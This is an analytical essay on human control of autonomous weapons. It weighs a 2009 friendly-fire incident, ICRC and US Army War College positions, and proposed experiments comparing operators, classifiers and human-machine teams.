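In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, draws a different lesson from a mistaken shooting. He recounts that in August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

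Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but should not have made the decision. Autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where little could cause a misclassification. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgement, which more data and computing power won't supply.

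The shooting is evidence of how badly human judgement can fail, even with air support, radios and well-trained soldiers, but it doesn't show whether a machine would have done better or worse. The suggestion about contradictions is still valuable because it has software prompt a person to reconsider, which reverses the usual arrangement. The three reports may have seemed convincing because everyone expected an enemy attack. That expectation would not have affected a program that compared the location with a current map of friendly positions.

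The ICRC also wants judgement to stay close to the attack. Boulanin and colleagues argue that decisions made during design and planning help but can't replace the user's judgement about a specific attack. Bode and Watts want people to keep assessing specific targets.

Human control doesn't always require live video. Boulanin and colleagues accept that some weapons used against objects might need no supervision during an attack, in narrow circumstances where other limits make their effects certain enough. They expect weapons used against people to need closer control.

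Close control takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. By that count, a drone with a single payload needs three people and a group of ten such drones needs 21, which would remove much of the staff savings that make autonomy attractive.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, gives more weight to decisions made before launch. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. The study proposes certifying the people who plan these missions, specifying what a commander must do before launch, and using a checklist to set the restrictions for each mission. It also suggests a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation.

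The checklist and the database would be useful under any of these views. But if designing and launching a weapon are enough to control it, then every weapon counts as under human control, whether it searches an empty field for ten minutes or searches above a busy road for two hours.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could test much of this disagreement in one experiment by giving the same recorded scenes to trained operators alone, to the classifier alone, and to operators working with the classifier under approval and under veto. Most labels would be correct, a few would be wrong, and some scenes would be unlike the training images. They would count wrong attacks and lost targets for each group. The Australian cadet experiment compared people with and without labels, but its researchers chose which labels would be wrong, so it could not measure a real classifier's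 errors.

How often people and the classifier make the same errors matters as much as either error rate. Suppose people alone would attack 10% of harmless vehicles and the classifier alone would attack 2%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 0.2% of harmless vehicles, so requiring both to agree before an attack would prevent nine in ten of the classifier's wrong attacks. But if operators accepted three quarters of the classifier's errors, as moderately experienced radiologists did with mammograms, 1.5% of harmless vehicles would still be attacked.

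Cummings's position would be stronger if the classifier alone easily outperformed the operators and the operators' interventions prevented few wrong attacks. Scharre's fail-safe would be worth keeping, even with mediocre operators, if a single fault caused the classifier to misidentify many similar vehicles in a row.

The researchers should also vary the time limit. Scharre noted in 2016 that a person and a computer together played better chess than a computer alone, but that the person added nothing when there were only 30 to 60 seconds per move, and might introduce errors. Repeating the experiment with 2, 10 and 60 seconds per target would show how much time an operator needs to be useful.

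To test the ICRC's claim, commanders could approve missions from planning files and later watch video of each resulting attack. The share of attacks they would have refused would measure how often judgement before launch allows attacks that commanders would reject on seeing them. They might refuse almost none on a ten-minute mission against tanks and many on a two-hour mission against trucks. In that case, judgement before launch would be enough only for the tank mission.

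In a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) challenges both the comparison of humans against autonomous weapons and the claim that the weapons will prove far more accurate. Including human-machine teams in the comparison would answer part of that objection. But the ICRC also has an ethical reason for keeping people involved, which does not depend on error rates: someone should intend each use of force and bear moral responsibility for it.
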